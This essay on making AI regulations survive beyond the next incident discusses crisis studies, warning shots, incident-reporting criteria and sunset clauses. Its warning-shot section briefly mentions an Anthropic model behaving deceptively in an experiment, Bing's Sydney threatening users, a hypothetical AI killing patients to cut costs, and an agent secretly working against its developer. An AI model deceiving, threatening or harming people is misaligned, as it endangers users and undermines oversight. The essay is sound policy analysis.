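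The EU's postponement has also delayed one of the Dutch safeguards. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights before they use many high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets benefits. This requirement would create much of the legal duty that the Dutch parliament asked for in 2022, but it is one of the postponed high-risk duties and now starts in December 2027, almost seven years after the government resigned. A national reform that depends on an international law can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the scandal that prompted it.

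Similar failures continued in other agencies after both scandals. Until 2023, the Dutch agency for student grants used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for fraud, and this affected students from migrant families most. The responsible minister apologised in 2024. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between 2022 and 2024 under another partly automated system. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the department kept cancelling payments without doing so.

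## How to prepare AI reforms that could outlast the next incident

Nobody knows when the next serious AI incident will come, so most advice on making reforms last is about what to do before it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House study, argues that binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The United States does not want to constrain its own companies, China will not let outsiders inspect the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training), and many other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The study calls preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" because it would be better for governments to agree without one.

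### Three crises and four factors

The Chatham House team interviewed crisis experts in 2025 and compared three past crises. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, governments relied on existing institutions and turned one forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial regulators. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, but governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement they eventually adopted leaves many important commitments vague or voluntary.

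Chatham House concludes that four factors help decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules: framing, legitimate authority, existing pathways and aligned incentives. People have to see the incident as a shared threat, not an isolated failure. Someone needs the ability to act quickly and the accepted authority to do so. Laws, forums or emergency procedures for carrying out decisions have to exist already. Enough governments and companies also have to gain from keeping the reform, which is the factor most relevant to durability.

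Three cases cannot prove that these factors matter. Four factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and three crises cover at most three of them. The 2008 crisis had all four factors and COVID-19 had few, so any one of the four, or something else, could explain the difference. The researchers also knew how each crisis had ended when they judged factors such as whether authority had been legitimate. They mostly studied whether rules changed, not how long the changes lasted.

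The study also suggests that durable rules are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, but Chernobyl, one of its examples of success, is better evidence for the value of existing pathways for making rules. The accident, at a Soviet reactor, hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States. Governments still adopted two conventions within five months, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them.

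Chatham House and Romano disagree about the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Chatham House team thinks governments could act fast because experts understood how trouble spreads from bank to bank. Romano thinks lawmakers act after a crash before anyone knows what caused it. Both could be right, since central bankers can know how to stop a panic even when legislators don't know which law would have prevented it. Similarly, engineers might shut down a faulty AI system within hours, long before investigators could tell parliament what to require of the next one.

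### The dispute over warning shots

In AI policy, a warning shot is a smaller AI disaster, or a near miss, that persuades people to act before a larger one. Some people expect warning shots to bring strong rules, reasoning that the worst AI risks sound like science fiction until something concrete happens. An incident may help later even if it leads to no treaty. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect their plants, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl.

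Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, rejects this hope in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Elmore argues that the meaning of an event is not self-evident, and imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. In this scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has accepted another explanation or stopped following the story. Some people debate whether the hospitals should have kept those patients alive at all.

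Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. Most of that has to come from earlier campaigning, so campaigners save no work by waiting for a disaster.

Elmore's evidence is weaker than the argument. The hospital story is invented, and the real examples are an experiment in which an Anthropic model behaved deceptively and AI systems' success at versions of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Experts argued over whether these results counted, and the public moved on. But neither result hurt anyone, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to deaths. Stefan Torges, who made a similar objection in a reply to the essay, thinks the release of ChatGPT was a better example of a shock because it led to a burst of policymaking, though not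 much of it lasted.

Near misses are especially easy to dismiss because anyone who doubts the danger can cite them as proof that nothing bad happens. Another reply quotes the writer Gwern, who says that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion, not a fact. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch.

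The Grok scandal suggests that Elmore's argument applies more to some harms than to others. Anyone with an X account could see the images, nobody seriously disputed where they came from, and people already condemned that kind of abuse. Legislators had already begun work on most of the bills. The public would find it much harder to recognise an AI agent that quietly worked against its developer's instructions, so prior campaigning would matter more.

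Some people think leaders may act on AI without any disaster, because an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, politicians included, whereas a politician in 1937 could wait for a drug scandal without much personal risk. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war, and that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one, though those governments responded by building the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament in 1946 but could not agree on terms, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968.

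More recent evidence suggests that governments act on harm they expect. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. The US government withheld two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of what they could do. Both were executive measures that the same leaders could reverse, so they are weak evidence that leaders will bind themselves or their successors.

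### Drafts and staff

Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties before a crisis. The drafts would settle the main duties and means of enforcement, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis. Countries would agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger measures such as compulsory reporting. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would get more money and a formal role in emergencies. National laws would give governments temporary powers that take effect only under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and officials would rehearse how to explain an incident to the public. Poorer countries would get help to prepare, because many of them had to follow rules written by others after the 2008 financial crisis.

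Its main example of early drafting is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft existed years before enough governments would support it. No disaster led to its adoption, so the example is good evidence for drafting early but doesn't support waiting for a crisis.

A prepared plan can also go wrong when legislators use it. Britain had planned changes to its insolvency law before the pandemic and passed a version of them in 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* criticises the result because the act departed from the plan in important ways and because the rush left no time to work out how the new procedures would fit with the old ones. A list of good ideas for AI rules would be even less useful than such a plan, so drafters would need to settle in advance which agency applies each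 rule, which existing laws it overlaps with and what happens where they conflict.

Standing arrangements may last longer if people use them often. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* recommends copying the humanitarian cluster system, which followed the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The system puts a lead agency in charge of each kind of aid, such as shelter or health. Aid agencies have stayed familiar with it by using it in many emergencies since, whereas an AI crisis plan might go unused for years.

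*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) puts more emphasis on staff and information than on draft rules. It argues that AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years, but that nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules it will need. It also argues that a technology with that much military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that a competent agency takes years to build. It concludes that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. That means requiring reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies guard their models against theft, and paying enough to hire experts.

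Winter and Bullock don't set out to explain durability in their essay, but their advice fits the history of drug regulation, in which the FDA already existed when Congress gave it stronger powers. They support the advice with examples but don't test it. They praise Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but don't show that the money has led to better rules. They also argue that a 5% chance of a useful result would justify almost any public spending, given what is at stake. That argument holds only if the spending has no comparable chance of doing harm.

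Winter and Bullock worry that an agency with new abilities may look for reasons to use them, and that a government may turn its powers on its opponents. Because of the second risk, they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their advice conflicts with that of Chatham House, which wants governments to have emergency powers that start automatically. Strict triggers and court review would reduce the risk of misuse, but courts are often slow to act in an emergency.

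Expertise is also hard to protect from politics. In reply to a summary of Bullock's (2026) essay, one reader said that it would be harder to build an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission because the US Supreme Court had just let presidents dismiss the agency's heads at will.

### Rules for recognising an incident

Powers that take effect after an incident depend on a rule for what counts as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten cases. An official would first ask whether AI helped cause the harm and whether the law excludes the case, as it might for military uses. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, would call for an international response at once. For the rest, the official would check whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether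 containing it takes several countries, whether it does permanent damage abroad, and whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider problem. Five of the ten cases qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three qualified for neither.

The exercise exposed gaps in laws already passed. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, when it may be too late to act. The law also treats each incident separately. At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were making about 6,700 images an hour, and an official who assessed them one by one might never have recognized an emergency.

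Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would always be in effect, but it would never take effect if it required a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do, which is to accept a normal level of fraud and react when losses exceed it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, 70,000 of whom usually show such signs, and a regulator sets the limit at 90,000. If the number rises to 100,000 after an update, the company has to report the increase, even though no single conversation stands out.

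This was a modest test because the same team wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, so we can't tell how many real incidents the criteria would catch. The deepfake case and the psychological one qualified only because the team considered the harms together. Neither reached "severe" in any single category on the written scale, and an official who wanted to avoid a fight with a company could have decided that they didn't qualify.

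Companies also need a reason to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that a single system rarely works for both teaching people about safety and punishing those at fault, because staff who expect a fine keep quiet, so they suggest a separate system for each. Aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of worker. Regular reports would also give an AI agency work between disasters, which might help it defend its budget.

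### Choices about the law itself

An executive order is quicker than a statute but easier to undo. After President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent an email every few months, and they note that the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the order. Industry opposition can't explain that, though some conservatives had objected to the rule's legal basis. A government that starts with an order could treat it as a stopgap and seek a statute before the next election.

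Legislators also have to decide how much detail to fix in the statute. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best reasoning models, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure excludes earlier research, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers. But an agency can also narrow the definition without a vote, much as agencies have changed offshore drilling rules under new presidents. A statute could fix the duties themselves, let the agency update only the technical definitions, and require it to publish its reasons.

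The most disputed choice is whether a law should expire. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin argue that financial laws passed after a crisis, and the regulations under them, should have sunset clauses. Their reasons include the problems behind Romano's iron law, such as haste, and the fact that market participants keep finding ways around the rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) reports that Romano would add an automatic review of how regulators had applied the law. Romano and Levin compare the process to evolution, in which mutation and recombination revise what already exists. Unlike survival under natural selection, however, a law's renewal depends on votes in the legislature, so a useful law can still lapse.

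Past sunset clauses give limited support to the proposal. Many American states set end dates for their agencies in the 1970s and 1980s. The early reviews probably did some good, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, but agencies learned how to survive them, and several states had dropped or weakened the system by the 1990s. In Britain, *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* says that end dates and reviews in emergency laws are sometimes concessions with no realistic chance of changing what the government does. Sunset clauses may therefore fail to restrain powers that a government wants to keep, and still endanger rules that a strong industry opposes.

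Sponsors often accept an end date because they think it will win votes. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults, who each read about a health law with a fixed end date, an end date that depended on an evaluation, or no end date. An end date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The experiment covered only two topics, and legislators bargaining over a bill may respond differently from the public. Still, sponsors who give up permanence may gain fewer votes than they expect.

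A scheduled review avoids some of these problems. Legislators have to reconsider the law on a set date, but it stays in force unless they vote to change it. They may ignore the review, so the law could also require the regulator to publish evidence and recommend changes before each one.

Finally, legislators can write a general right or give a particular body the job of enforcing a rule. Chilton and Versteeg's results on organizational rights favour giving the job to a body, although they studied constitutions. The body needs legal standing to bring cases to court and funding that does not depend on a yearly vote. Unions, patient groups and consumer organisations could have standing too, in case the regulator stops enforcing the rule.

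### One incident and three possible laws

In an invented country, twelve ambulance services use the same AI system to decide which emergency calls come first. An update makes the system rank some heart attacks too low, and about 60 people die over three weeks. The developer's testers had noticed the fault a month earlier but told nobody outside the company.

The next day, the health minister could issue an order banning AI from ranking emergency calls. Parliament could instead pass a permanent law giving everyone a right to safe AI in public services and letting injured people sue. Or it could pass a law requiring developers to report faults and get approval for each update from the existing medical regulator. Supplier fees would fund this work, the regulator could decide which systems the law covers, and parliament would review the law every three years without setting an end date. Ambulance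 workers' unions and patient groups could take suppliers or the regulator to court.

Four years later, a new minister has promised shorter waiting times, and suppliers are selling a system that talks to callers and sends ambulances itself.

| | Order banning AI ranking | Right to safe AI | Reporting and approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | The new minister | Parliament | Parliament |
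| Does it cover the new system? | Perhaps not, since the system does more than rank calls | Yes, but judges have to decide what "safe" means | Yes, if the regulator adds it |
| Who acts on a breach? | The ministry | Injured people | The regulator, unions and patient groups |
| Main weakness | Depends on one official | Suing is slow and costly | Hard to pass, and the regulator may become slow or lax |

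The new minister would probably cancel the order. The right would probably stay in law, because few politicians would vote against safe AI, but a bereaved family would have to prove that the system was unsafe while the supplier held most of the records. The third law has the best chance of still affecting what suppliers do, because those that have paid for approval would want to keep unapproved competitors out, and ambulance workers would notice many of the failures.

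The third law could still fail. The minister could appoint a regulator who approves everything, or slow approvals could turn the public against the law by delaying an update that would save lives. A supplier could also challenge the law in court, as xAI challenged Minnesota's ban. Drafters could limit the damage by defining each duty narrowly and writing the law so that the rest survives if a court strikes one duty down.

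Preparation matters most for the third law because it is the hardest to write and pass quickly. Suppose the order has an 80% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 15% chance of still working after ten years, while the third law has a 20% chance of passing and, if passed, a 60% chance of still working. Each has a 12% chance of being adopted and still working after ten years. If a tested draft and trained staff double the third law's chance of passing, its overall chance rises to 24%. The minister could also issue the order at once and let it lapse when parliament passes the law.

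### Where the comparison with constitutions breaks down

Much of the best evidence on how long rules last comes from constitutions, which differ from AI laws in ways that affect this advice. Most obviously, AI laws can become outdated faster. A limit of two presidential terms means much the same after fifty years, but a limit based on computing power may miss dangerous models after two years. An AI rule can therefore lose its effect without anyone breaking or repealing it. This seems to favour rules that are easy to update, though the finding that easily amended constitutions last longer is disputed and adds little support.

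With AI, causes are also easier to dispute. Everyone can see when a president cancels an election, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its system caused a death, or that it skipped a safety test. Weingast's theory of how people defend limits would then hardly apply until somebody established the facts. Reporting duties, investigators and whistleblowers could make violations of an AI law easier to recognize, which is partly what clear wording does for a constitution.

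Unlike governments, companies can move. Winter and Bullock warn in a shorter version of their essay that strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. How much this matters depends on the rule. A company that moved abroad would still have to follow the ambulance law to sell to the country's ambulance services, but it could escape a limit on training by training its models elsewhere. AI laws do have one advantage over constitutions. A constitution has to restrain the people who command the army, while the government that enforces an AI law is usually stronger than the companies it regulates.

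Rivals may not follow either. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three crisis exercises that RAND, a research organisation, helped run for senior European officials. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The organisers then introduced an equally capable rival with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download, and the ministers lost the leverage they had had over FlowGPT. Because the rival was scripted, the exercises show why such a model would be a problem, but not how likely it is.

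If a country limits how its companies train AI and rival countries don't, those companies may fall behind, and the pressure to repeal the limit grows each year. By contrast, a country rarely loses much by keeping free elections when its neighbour abolishes them. The ambulance law faces less of this competitive pressure because it treats foreign and domestic suppliers alike. A limit on training would probably need an agreement with rival countries to last, even if every party in parliament had voted for it after a disaster.
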